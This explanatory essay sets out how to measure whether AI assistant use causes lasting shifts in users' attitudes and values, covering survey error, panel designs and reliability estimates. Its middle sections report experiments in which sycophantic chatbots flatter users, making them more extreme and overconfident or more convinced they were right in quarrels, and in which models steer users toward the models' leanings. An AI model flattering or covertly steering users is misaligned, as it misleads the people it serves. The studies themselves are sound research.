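# Measuring whether AI use causes lasting shifts in users' attitudes and values

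## What a claim of lasting change has to rule out

Preference drift is a gradual change in what people want or value. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are one possible cause, and researchers can use surveys to look for their influence. But even the simplest survey result can be hard to interpret. Suppose that in January a person rates their support for a tax on sugary drinks at 4 on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). They then use an assistant every day for five months, and in June they answer the same question with a 6.

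It is tempting to credit the assistant. But at least five things could have happened, alone or together, and the June answer would look the same under any of them:

1. The person's view never moved, and the two answers differ through random error: a hasty click, or a toss-up between two boxes. A study handles this by asking several questions about the same thing and estimating how much of the variation in answers is noise.
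2. The view moved, but only for an afternoon. A good mood or that morning's news lifted the answer, and by July it would have been back at 4. Catching this takes further rounds of questioning, some of them long after the first.
3. The question came to mean something else to the person. In January they pictured a tax on shoppers, in June a tax on manufacturers. Here the study has to check that its questions still work in the same way each time.
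4. Support would have risen to 6 without the assistant, because of a new baby or a year of public argument about obesity. The remedy is a comparison with similar people who did not use the assistant.
5. The assistant caused a change that lasted. There is no separate test for this one. It is what remains after the study has dealt with the other four, and its size is the difference between users and non-users at a late follow-up.

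People's survey answers changed between interviews long before AI assistants existed, so explanations other than AI use are plausible. *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?* (Dias, 2025) reviews sixty years of debate among political scientists about how much people's policy opinions really change. In 1964, Philip Converse found that only about thirteen in twenty people took the same side of an issue in successive interviews, when ten in twenty would have done so by chance. He thought that much of the public was shifting at random. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that ambiguous questions had produced much of the apparent change, and that opinions look far steadier after a statistical correction for this. Later researchers have weighed these two explanations differently.

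### An answer and its parts

Most work on the problem starts from one equation:

answer = true score + error

The true score is the part of the answer that reflects the person's actual position at that moment. The error is the haphazard part, which would average out to zero if the person could answer afresh many times. Writing the equation once for each month and subtracting gives:

change in answer = change in true score + (June error − January error)

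So a person whose true score was 5 in both months, with an error of −1 in January and +1 in June, would give the 4 and the 6 in the example. From those two answers alone, nobody could tell this person from one whose true score rose two points. The average change in a large group is easier to measure. If each error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in one person's measured change has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, but the average over 1,000 people will typically be off by only about 0.04 points.

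But averaging does not rule out the other explanations. A mood briefly changes the true score, and a shared cause such as an election can lift thousands of people's moods in the same week. If people start to read the question differently, that undermines the equation, because the same position now produces a different answer. A change that would have happened anyway is also a real change in the true score, but AI use did not cause it.

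The design of the study therefore matters as much as the questions. A panel study questions the same people repeatedly, in rounds called waves. Without a panel, the January and June averages could differ simply because different people answered. A control group goes through the same waves without the assistant, or with something else in its place. Suppose average support rises from 4.0 to 4.5 among the assistant's users and from 4.0 to 4.3 in the control group. The assistant could then account for only 0.2 points of the rise among its users.

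That subtraction is less reliable the more the groups differ in other ways. People who choose to use an assistant may be younger, work in different jobs, or already be changing their minds about things. Random assignment solves this problem by leaving only chance differences between the groups at the start, and these tend to shrink as the groups get larger. But it only gives an average effect. Nobody can observe the same person's June both with and without the assistant, so even a perfect experiment could not establish that the assistant moved this particular person from 4 to 6.

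### Attitudes, values, beliefs and preferences

The sugar-tax question measures an attitude, which is a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular object, such as a policy, group or practice. In *Attitudes*, Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues distinguish attitudes from beliefs, which concern how likely it is that a thing has some property. Evidence can count for or against the belief that the tax will reduce obesity, but two people who agree on all the evidence may still differ in their attitude to the tax. An assistant could plausibly influence either, for instance by correcting a belief, which may then change the attitude.

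*Towards a Sociology of Attitudes* distinguishes personal preferences and tastes from social attitudes, which it treats as judgements about what is good or ought to be done. On that usage, liking water better than cola is a preference, and thinking that the state should tax cola is an attitude. The phrase "preference drift" covers both wants and values, so a study has to specify which it measured.

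A value is a general goal, such as security or achievement, that a person ranks against other goals across many situations. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose questionnaires are widely used, distinguishes ten values. His *Basic Human Values* arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values opposite. For example, seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of looking after others. The ranking is essential because nearly everyone approves of both kindness and success, but people differ in which they put first.

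Psychologists generally expect values to change more slowly than attitudes, partly because values are more abstract. A new fact about sugary drinks can reverse someone's opinion of a tax on them without changing how much they value security. In *Dual Route to value change*, Bardi and Goodwin draw on earlier work to give another reason, that values are central to how people see themselves. Attitudes are not always stored in memory. As Albarracin and colleagues point out, people often form an evaluation on the spot from whatever is in mind, and an assistant's answer from ten minutes earlier may well be in mind.

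The evidence mostly fits this expectation. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues questioned 270 people in their twenties three times at four-year intervals. The correlation between one wave and the next, averaged over the ten values, was 0.69 for the first interval and 0.77 for the second, which is high for an age when lives change a great deal. But these correlations only measure whether people kept their order relative to one another. They would not change if an assistant raised everyone's score on a value by the same amount.

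Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, say it is disputed whether attitudes can change faster than values. Studies comparing the stability of political values, such as belief in equal opportunity or limited government, with that of party loyalty have produced opposite results. *Party identification and core political values* found that party loyalty was more stable in American panel data from 1992 to 1996, while Evans and Neundorf found that political values were more stable in Britain between 1991 and 2007. These political values are close to policy opinions, so neither result is strong evidence about Schwartz's broader values. So it is sensible to assume by default that values change slowly. On that assumption, a five-month study of an AI assistant would be expected to find that attitudes changed and values did not, whether or not the assistant would shift values over five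 years.

A study also can't infer a change in values from a change in opinions, or the reverse. Dias tested in two large panels whether people keep the opinions that match their values, and found that agreement with their party predicted which opinions lasted much better than agreement with their values did. This suggests that even a stable opinion is weak evidence of an underlying value, so a change in opinion is weak evidence of a change in values.

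People's values change even without AI. *Change in personal culture over the life course* pooled 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries. There were lasting changes within individuals, but they were small compared with the stable differences between people. Some changes have causes that could easily coincide with starting to use an AI assistant. Schwartz cites research in which people whose jobs gave them freedom of choice came to value self-direction more and conformity less. Someone promoted into such a job might well start using an assistant in the same month, and in a simple comparison of users with non-users, the job's effect would look like an effect of the assistant.

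### Why researchers ask now

Rare effects matter partly because so many people use AI. OpenAI announced a collective 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The number of distinct people is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, which explains that the count is based on accounts and browser cookies, so one person can be counted more than once. Even if the true number is much lower, an effect on one user in a hundred would reach millions of people, but it would be very hard to find in a sample of a few hundred.

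People worry that AI use could cause lasting shifts in three ways, each of which would produce a different pattern in the data. A model may have leanings from its training that would shift its users' views in one direction. It may flatter users by agreeing with whatever they already think. Or someone may deliberately set it up to persuade, in which case the direction of the shift would depend on that person's aims.

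A careless analysis would miss the effect of flattery, which can push users in opposite directions. Suppose half the users start at 3 on an attitude scale and half at 5, and five months of agreeable conversation move the first half to 2 and the second to 6. The average is still 4, so a study that compared only averages would report no effect, even though every user moved and the gap between the two groups doubled.

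Deliberate persuasion has the most experimental work behind it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, quotes researchers who found frontier AI more persuasive in conversation than the best-prepared human experts they could recruit. They say the open question is now "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use this ability. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, is less alarmed, because experimenters pay people to talk to a chatbot, whereas a persuader in the outside world must first get people's attention. That is a fair objection to fears about campaign chatbots, but it has less force for an assistant that people already open every day for their own reasons, which is where a slow drift would be most likely to occur.

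### What a complete claim contains

"AI use changes people's values" is too vague to test. A complete claim specifies the users, the assistant, the alternative to using it, the attitude or value, and the length of time. For the sugar tax, a complete claim might be that among British adults who had never used an assistant, five months of daily use of assistant X in place of a search engine raised average support for the tax by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and that half of that rise remained a year after they stopped.

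The size of the effect depends on what people would have used instead of the assistant, which is easy to leave out. Suppose people with no source of information stay at 4.0, people with a search engine rise to 4.4, and people with the assistant rise to 4.5. The assistant's effect is then 0.5 points compared with no source and 0.1 points compared with search. Both figures are correct, but the second is more useful for understanding what AI in particular is doing, since few people would otherwise look up nothing at all.

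Naming the assistant matters because companies replace the model behind a product, sometimes in the middle of a study, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor. It also matters to name the attitude in advance, so that a chance result isn't mistaken for an effect. If researchers test forty unrelated questions, about two will cross the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance even if the assistant has no effect.

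The claim must also state how long participants used the assistant and how much time passed after they stopped. Persistence is the share of an initial effect that remains at a stated later time. In the sugar-tax claim, it is 50 per cent after a year. If participants are still using the assistant daily when they answer the last question, continued use may be sustaining the effect, and it is unknown how much would remain if they stopped.

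Even a complete and correct claim of lasting change doesn't settle whether the change was good. Whether people ought to support a sugar tax, for example, depends on the merits of the tax. Nor does the claim settle whether people reached their new view freely. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that a person can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. A user who weighed good arguments and a user whom the assistant misled may give the same survey answer. The same difficulty arises with values. Bardi and Goodwin note that people can decide for themselves how important a value is to them, and they might have decided by talking it over with an assistant. Asking people directly helps only a little because, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), someone who was manipulated feels "played" in retrospect only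 if they are aware that something changed.

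## Choosing which attitudes and values to measure

People talk to AI assistants about almost anything, but a survey has room for a few dozen questions at most. Researchers therefore have to choose which attitudes and values to track, and it makes sense to start with the ways they think an assistant might be changing people.

If researchers suspect that users adopt a model's leanings, they should ask about topics on which the model has leanings, which they can identify beforehand by giving it the survey questions. If they suspect flattery, they need topics that divide users, because the direction of each person's change will depend on their initial view. If they suspect that people who all consult a few similar models will come to think alike, they need topics on which users' opinions vary widely at the start, because otherwise those opinions will have little room to converge.

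### Three patterns of change

Each suspected effect would produce a different pattern in the data. Users may move toward the model's position, which shifts the average. They may move further in the direction they already leaned, which makes them more extreme. Or they may become more alike, which narrows the spread of opinion. The table gives an example of each for a group whose attitudes initially follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1.

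| What happens | Change in the average | Average movement in each person's own direction | SD afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves up by 0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| People above 0 move up by 0.2, people below 0 move down by 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 1.17 |
| Everyone moves a quarter of the way to the average | 0 | −0.2 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the changes in the two halves cancel out in the average, as they did for the flattered users who started at 3 and 5. To detect this movement, an analyst can reverse the sign of the change for everyone who started below the middle. The change is then +0.2 in both halves and in the overall average.

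Random error affects this calculation. Someone who clicked too high by accident in January will probably answer lower in June, so people seem to drift back toward the middle even when nobody's view has changed. Researchers can correct for this by sorting the control group by its January answers too, then comparing treated and control participants who gave similar answers in January.

The patterns can also occur together. If the model's position is +1 and every user moves a tenth of the way there, the average rises by 0.1 and the SD falls from 1 to 0.9. A study should therefore report all three figures, whichever one was expected to change.

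### What experiments suggest about each pattern

Nearly all the evidence comes from people who answered questions minutes after using a model. It can't show that any shift lasted, but it is a reasonable guide to which attitudes and values to measure.

There are fairly good reasons to expect a shift in the average. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 people for their views on four policy proposals each. For each proposal, they randomly assigned people to answer with or without first spending at least three minutes with a chatbot that had strong leanings on the subject. About two-thirds of people's messages were requests for information, and only about one in seven involved any debate. Even so, people who had the chatbot were 5 percentage points more likely to give the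 same answer as the model, though they never saw its answer. Some of the difference may come from thinking for longer, because people with a chatbot typically took nearly four minutes to answer, compared with 16 seconds for those without one.

Aldahoul and colleagues compared the positions of 31 models with those of American voters and found that many models lean left on one issue and right on another. Mistral Nemo, for example, was strongly liberal on healthcare and immigration but strongly conservative on gun control. If researchers combined its users' answers into one left-right score, leftward shifts on healthcare and immigration could cancel out a rightward shift on gun control. It is safer to score each topic separately, by whether users moved toward the model's position on it.

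AI-written text may shift attitudes even without a conversation. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's accounts, and others read accounts that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote without political instructions. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). GPT-4o's readers averaged 3.57 and Wikipedia's 3.47, a difference of 0.14 SD.

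These events probably showed an effect partly because they were obscure. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that famous events would probably have produced no effect, because many people already have firm views about them. Researchers are therefore more likely to detect an effect if they ask about unfamiliar subjects, but the result is a poor guide to what happens to the attitudes people hold most strongly.

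Attitudes can also shift on familiar subjects. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants included a comparison group who recorded their views without talking to a model. The people who talked to GPT-4o became more favourable to feminism, even when it had no instructions to take a side.

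Flattery is harder to judge. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments on it with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short chat with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, one with a chatbot instructed to question them, and one with a chatbot given no instructions. A fourth group chatted about cats and dogs. The later experiments used newer models and added abortion, immigration and healthcare.

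People who talked to a validating (sycophantic) chatbot became more extreme and more certain, while the questioning chatbot had the opposite effect. In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the facts a chatbot offered from its validation. One-sided facts caused most of the effect on extremity, and validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. But Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the standard models, without special instructions, had no effect on political attitudes. So these experiments show what a deliberately flattering chatbot can do, but such a chatbot may be quite different from the ones most people use.

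Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how people judge their own conduct in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real past quarrel with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people with the endorsing chatbot felt about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to make amends than people with the disapproving one. No group used a neutral chatbot or went without one, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from endorsement and how much from disapproval.

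A survey of political attitudes would not normally include these outcomes. If flattery mainly affects how people see themselves and those close to them, a study of policy opinions could miss the effect entirely. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tracked such personal outcomes over three weeks in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*.

There is also good evidence against expecting chatbot use to make people's views more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money or deciding how much to share with someone else. Participants first reported which way they were leaning, then decided without a chatbot, with an ordinary one, or with one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was itself flattering, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's side than against it. Yet the choices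 of people with opposite leanings were 0.22 SD closer together in this group than in the group with no chatbot. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect but didn't move people's choices further apart.

Their explanation is that even a flattering adviser passes on useful information. That seems plausible for an investment problem, but people have been arguing about abortion for decades, so a chatbot may have less useful information to offset its flattery. Frantzi and colleagues found no link between sycophancy and opinion change in conversations about feminism, but GPT-4o was sycophantic in nearly all of them, which left few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison.

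The same result from Conlon and Schwardmann is the best support for the third pattern, in which users become more alike. The evidence on policy opinions weakly suggests the opposite. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models. Most discussed policy proposals, and the rest discussed travel. The standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10 among those who discussed policy, although the difference from the travel group fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

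Hewitt and colleagues also found that the six models, each from a different company, had much the same effects. If rival assistants shift users' attitudes in the same direction, comparing one assistant's users with another's will not reveal the shift.

On this evidence, movement toward the model's position is the most likely pattern for ordinary assistants. Researchers can check for the other two patterns with little extra work if they record each person's position before that person starts using the assistant. They should also ask how certain people are, because someone who already answers 7 out of 7 can't give a more extreme answer but can still become more certain.

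### Single questions, scales and the values questionnaire

The quickest measure is a single question about a policy, which people can answer in seconds and researchers can match exactly to a topic on which the model leans. Frantzi and colleagues asked just one question on feminism because they worried that repeated questions before the conversation would fix people's starting position in their minds and make them reluctant to depart from it. They also mixed in questions on social media and climate change to make the feminism question less conspicuous.

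Single questions have two main weaknesses. They are subject to random error, which the next section covers, and they can be too coarse. For example, Aldahoul and colleagues recorded whether a person's answer matched the model's, which detects only people who change sides. This measure would miss someone who went from strongly to mildly opposing a sugar tax, even though that is a large shift.

A multi-item scale averages the answers to several questions about one object. For the sugar tax, people might rate their agreement with five statements on matters such as whether the tax is fair to poorer households and whether the state should influence what people drink. Some statements should favour the tax and others oppose it, so that a person who agrees with everything doesn't come out as a supporter. Averaging cancels out much of the random error, but it can also dilute a real effect. If the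 assistant persuades people only that the tax is fair, and agreement with that statement rises by 0.5 points, the five-item average rises by just 0.1. Researchers should also look at the items separately to see whether the whole attitude changed or only one part of it.

Neither instrument measures values. The most developed one that does is Schwartz's revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). Respondents read 57 short descriptions of what matters to a person and rate how much that person is like them, from 1 to 6. Three descriptions cover each of 19 values. Schwartz got these 19 by dividing his original ten more finely, for example by separating personal security from the security of society.

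The 19 values keep the circular order of the original ten. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), which used the questionnaire in an experiment with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, explains how the values form four larger groups. Openness to change, which includes independence and novelty, lies opposite conservation, which includes security and tradition. Self-enhancement, meaning success and power, lies opposite self-transcendence, meaning concern for other people and for nature.

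Raw scores on the questionnaire are misleading because some people rate nearly everything as important, while others give few high ratings. For example, one respondent might average 4.8 over all 57 items and give achievement a 4, while another averages 3.0 and gives it a 3. The first has the higher raw score for achievement. But people weigh values against one another when they make choices, so the relevant measure is how important achievement is relative to the person's other values. Analysts therefore subtract each person's own average from their scores. Achievement then scores −0.8 for the first respondent and 0 for the second, so it matters less to the first, relative to their other values.

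Subtracting a person's average from each of their scores can distort measurements of change. The 19 adjusted scores always add up to zero, so when one rises, at least one other has to fall. If someone's raw score for achievement rises by 0.95 and nothing else changes, their average rises by 0.05. Their adjusted score for achievement then rises by 0.90, and each of the other 18 falls by 0.05. A researcher could mistake those small falls for a loss of interest in security or kindness. In a real trade-off, the largest falls should be in the values opposite achievement on the circle. The subtraction also removes any change that affects all values equally, so the study should report people's overall averages too.

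The PVQ-RR is a good choice for researchers who suspect that AI use changes people's general priorities, for instance because an assistant encourages them to put their own goals first. It is a poor choice for testing whether a model's lean on one policy influences users, and its 57 questions are a lot to ask at every wave. Values probably change slowly, so a long study could use the PVQ-RR only at the beginning and the end and ask about attitudes more often.

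### Why to measure behaviour as well

A change in attitudes matters most if it affects what people do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that researchers can infer one from the other. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each person to sign a real petition, on subjects such as electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, these conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Support for the petition also rose, by 0.15 SD in the second experiment.

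However, the versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment, which combined different models and instructions, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

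Those correlations were calculated across versions of a conversation, so they don't show whether the individuals who warmed to a petition were also the ones who signed it. They are also very imprecise. With 15 versions, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, and with eight it runs from −0.60 to 0.79. Either experiment could therefore have missed a moderately strong link.

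A better reason to measure behaviour as well as attitudes is that they can change in different people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the conversations affected attitudes mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, and affected signing mostly among those who had. A supporter who gives the same rating before and after the conversation, but signs only because of it, would look unaffected in a study that measured only attitudes.

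For the sugar tax, researchers could offer participants real petitions for and against it, or let them donate part of their payment to a campaign on either side. Offering both sides matters because the assistant might shift people's views in either direction. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* describes another option.

A 2025 paper describes an experiment in which Fisher and colleagues had people divide up a budget. Politically biased models shifted people's allocations toward the models' bias, even when this went against their party loyalties. Researchers can also measure attitudes through what people write. Cheng and colleagues examined letters that participants wrote to the other person in a quarrel, and found that 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after disapproving AI replies, compared with 50 per cent after endorsing ones.

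Signing a petition may itself strengthen a person's support for the cause, so the attitude questions should come before the petition. In a study with several waves, the petition should probably come only in the last one.

### Outcomes that the assistant should not affect

The study should include a few questions solely to catch mistakes. These should ask about outcomes that AI use could not plausibly change but that other problems with the study could. If users and non-users drift apart on these questions too, something other than the assistant is causing the gap, such as differences in who joined each group or who dropped out.

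For example, support for a sugar tax might rise by 0.20 points more among users than among non-users, while support for keeping daylight saving time rises by 0.15 points more. If hardly anyone discussed clock changes with the assistant, something else probably caused the second difference, and it may have contributed to the first. Subtracting one from the other to get an effect of 0.05 would assume that this hidden cause affects both opinions equally, and nobody knows whether it does.

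Good checks are hard to find because people can ask a chatbot about anything. With participants' permission, researchers can search their conversations to see which subjects never came up. Attitudes to AI are a particularly bad choice, since merely using a chatbot may change them. Half of Hewitt and colleagues' topics concerned chatbots, which is partly why their control group also talked to a model, about travel. Fixed facts, such as where a person grew up, can expose careless answers but not a general drift in opinion. The climate question that Frantzi and colleagues used as a distraction could double as a check, though ten minutes on feminism might well put people in a frame of mind that affects their answers on other political subjects.

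As with the main outcomes, researchers should choose the checks in advance. They should also judge the checks together, because with five independent checks there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one will cross the 5 per cent threshold by chance alone. Passing the checks is reassuring only to the extent that the biases affecting the main outcome would also affect them. For example, a national row about obesity could raise support for a sugar tax among the kind of people who use assistants, but a check on opinions about daylight saving time would not detect this.

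## Separating real change from random error in answers

Researchers need to know how much of the variation in people's answers is random error. The obvious way to find out is to ask the same people the same question twice. If the question works well, people who gave high answers in January should also give high answers in June, and the correlation between the two sets of answers, which psychologists call the test-retest correlation, should be close to 1.

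A low correlation between two waves of answers, say 0.50, could mean that people kept their views but random error changed their answers, or that every answer was accurate and many people changed their minds. Two waves of data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. As Alwin (1989) explains in *Problems in the estimation and interpretation of the reliability of survey data*, a retest correlation measures reliability only if people's true scores have kept the same order. A study looking for changes in attitude can hardly assume that the order stayed the same.

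### How a third wave helps

Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that comes from true scores, and stability is the correlation between people's true scores at two times. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed how to estimate both from three waves of a survey. His method works because real changes accumulate over time. If the waves are in January, June and December, people will usually have moved further from their January positions by December than by June, but a hasty click in June has no effect on the December answer. If random error were the only reason answers changed, January's answers would correlate as strongly with December's as with June's. A weaker correlation over the longer period is a sign of real change.

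Call the three waves 0, 1 and 2, and suppose that the question has the same reliability, R, at each of them. The stability is s01 between the first two waves and s12 between the last two. Error weakens the correlation between any two waves by a factor of R, which gives three equations for the correlations between answers:

r01 = R × s01

r12 = R × s12

r02 = R × s01 × s12

Multiplying the first two equations gives R² × s01 × s12, which is the same as R × r02. Dividing by r02 then gives the reliability:

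R = r01 × r12 / r02

The stabilities follow in the same way: s01 = r02 / r12 and s12 = r02 / r01.

Suppose that r01 is 0.50, r12 is 0.52 and r02 is 0.40. The reliability is 0.50 × 0.52 / 0.40 = 0.65. The stabilities are 0.40 / 0.52 = 0.77 and 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. So the retest correlation of 0.50 was low mainly because of error, although people's views also changed somewhat.

A reliability estimate based on only three correlations can be imprecise. In this example, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.74 with 1,000 people, and from about 0.46 to 0.84 with 200. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) reports that the imprecision is worst when people's true scores change a lot between waves.

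### How reliable ordinary survey questions are

Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, applied Heise's method to 265 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Interviewers had questioned the same 1,276 people in 2006, 2008 and 2010. Median reliability was 0.92 for questions about facts (such as education or religion), 0.71 for beliefs and values, and 0.66 for attitudes. About a third of the variance in answers to a typical attitude question was therefore random error.

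These categories are loose, since Hout and Hastings count opinions on abortion as beliefs and values but opinions on government spending as attitudes. None of the questions comes from Schwartz's values questionnaire, so 0.71 is a poor guide to that questionnaire's reliability. Reliability also varies a great deal by topic, with a median of 0.84 for questions about sex and abortion but only 0.49 for questions about race.

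People's positions look much steadier once their answers are corrected for random error. Nearly all the questions about beliefs and values had stabilities above 0.80 over two years, which supports Achen's reply to Converse that much of the apparent change in public opinion comes from the questions.

Answers can be highly stable even when the average shifts a lot. The share of people with hardly any confidence in those running financial institutions rose from 15 per cent in 2006 to 42 per cent in 2010, during a recession. Stability still averaged 0.72, because people largely kept their order from most to least confident. Researchers therefore have to compare averages as well as stability.

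Better questions can prevent some of the error. Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, studied 96 attitude questions from American panels. Among questions with seven-point scales, reliability averaged 0.78 when every point had a verbal label and 0.57 when only the end points did. But only 13 questions had seven-point scales. Those about how liberal or conservative people were had full labels, while most policy questions had labels only at the ends, so the difference in subject may explain part of the gap.

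Longer response scales may also make answers more reliable. In *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, Antoun and Cernat (2026) analysed household panels in seven countries. Reliability was about 0.94 for factual questions and 0.77 for people's assessments of their own health, finances and satisfaction. For satisfaction questions, it was about 0.81 with ten-point scales and 0.75 with five-point or seven-point scales. However, each country's panel used a single scale length for these questions, so other differences between the panels could explain the gap.

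### What error does to individual changes

Random error does much more harm when researchers subtract one answer from another than when they use a single answer. Suppose a question has a reliability of 0.66, and people's answers in January and June correlate at 0.60. The stability of their views is then 0.60 / 0.66 = 0.91, so people have mostly kept their order relative to one another.

If the answers have a variance of 1 in each month, the changes from January to June have a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.80. The error in each answer has a variance of 1 − 0.66 = 0.34. Each change contains two such errors, which together contribute 0.68. That leaves 0.12 for real change, or 15 per cent of the total. The general formula, when reliability and variance are the same in both waves, is:

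real share of the variance in changes = (reliability − retest correlation) / (1 − retest correlation)

The 15 per cent is the share of variance in answer changes that reflects real change, not the share of people who changed their minds. A ranking of people by how much their answers changed would therefore mostly reflect chance. The real share is larger when people have had more time to change, and in the three-wave example it is 42 per cent between the first and last waves.

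Random error also makes the causes of change harder to detect. Suppose the true correlation between hours of assistant use and change in attitude is 0.30. Even with perfect records of use, the correlation with measured change would be only about 0.12, which is 0.30 multiplied by the square root of 0.15, the reliability of the change scores. A researcher could easily dismiss a correlation that small as unimportant.

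Clinical psychologists face a similar problem when they want to know whether a particular patient has improved. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, recommend a reliable change index, which is the person's change in score divided by the standard deviation that changes would have if they were all due to error. If someone's true score has stayed the same, there is about a 5 per cent chance that the index will be above 1.96 or below −1.96.

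For a seven-point question with a standard deviation of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.66, the calculation is:

standard deviation of the error in one answer = 1.5 × √(1 − 0.66) = 0.87

standard deviation of the error in a change = 0.87 × √2 = 1.24

smallest reliable change = 1.96 × 1.24 = 2.4 points

The person whose support for a sugar tax rose from 4 to 6 has an index of about 1.6, which is below the threshold. Since people can only choose whole numbers, their answer would have to change by at least three points to reach it.

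Jacobson and Truax use test-retest reliability, which is reasonable for a trait that hardly changes between the two tests. For attitudes that may have changed, it makes the threshold for reliable change too high. With a reliability of 0.60 instead of 0.66, the smallest reliable change would be 2.6 points.

The index misses most modest changes. Someone whose view really rose by one point has only about a one in eight chance of crossing the threshold. The index also flags about 50 of every 1,000 people whose views haven't changed. So if a study finds that 50 of 1,000 assistant users "reliably changed", random error alone could explain the result. Researchers need to check whether a larger share of users than of the control group crossed the threshold.

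### Why the users who changed most are misleading

Because of random error, people who give extreme answers tend to answer closer to the middle next time, even if their attitudes haven't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Revelle and Condon, in *Reliability*, mention such artefacts among the problems caused by unreliable measurement.

Jacobson and Truax give a formula that estimates a person's true score by pulling the answer toward the group's average:

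estimated true score = reliability × answer + (1 − reliability) × group average

If the average is 4 and the reliability is 0.66, someone who answers 7 has an estimated true score of 0.66 × 7 + 0.34 × 4 = 6.0. People who answered 7 in January will therefore average about 6 in June if their views stay the same. Researchers who gave an AI assistant only to the tax's strongest supporters, with no control group, could mistake this fall for a moderating effect of the assistant.

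The same problem arises when researchers look for the users who changed most, because any influence of the assistant should be easiest to see in them. Suppose the average answer stays the same from January to June, and researchers select the 10 per cent of users whose answers rose most. With the same question and a retest correlation of 0.60, this group's answers will have risen by about 2.4 points on average, but only 15 per cent of that, or 0.35 points, is real change. The rest appears because random error made their January answers about a point too low and their June answers about a point too high.

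Another survey would not necessarily reveal the mistake. If the researchers question the group again in July, its answers will fall by about a point, because the random errors that raised the June answers will be gone. They will still be about 1.4 points above January's, because the January answers were too low. The group will seem to have kept more than half of a large change. If researchers then interview its members about how AI changed their minds, most of those members will have hardly changed their minds, but some may come up with an explanation anyway.

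One solution is to select the biggest changers in the control group by the same rule and compare the two sets. Another is to select people using one set of answers and measure their change using another. For example, researchers studying strong opponents of the tax could ask about it twice before anyone uses the assistant. They would select people by their first answers and measure change from their second, because errors in the second answers did not affect who was selected.

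### Why averages are safer

Random error does much less harm in an experiment that compares group averages. If researchers randomly assign people to use an assistant or not, the errors in both groups' answers average out to about zero. The expected difference between the groups is then the same as with perfect measurement, as long as both groups still understand the question the same way.

An experiment can detect an average change even when the differences between users' measured changes are almost entirely random error. For example, an assistant might raise every user's support for a tax by exactly 0.2 points, while nobody's view changes for any other reason. Because the real change is the same for everyone, all the variance in measured changes comes from random error. The individual change scores then have zero reliability, but a large enough experiment would still detect the 0.2-point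 average increase.

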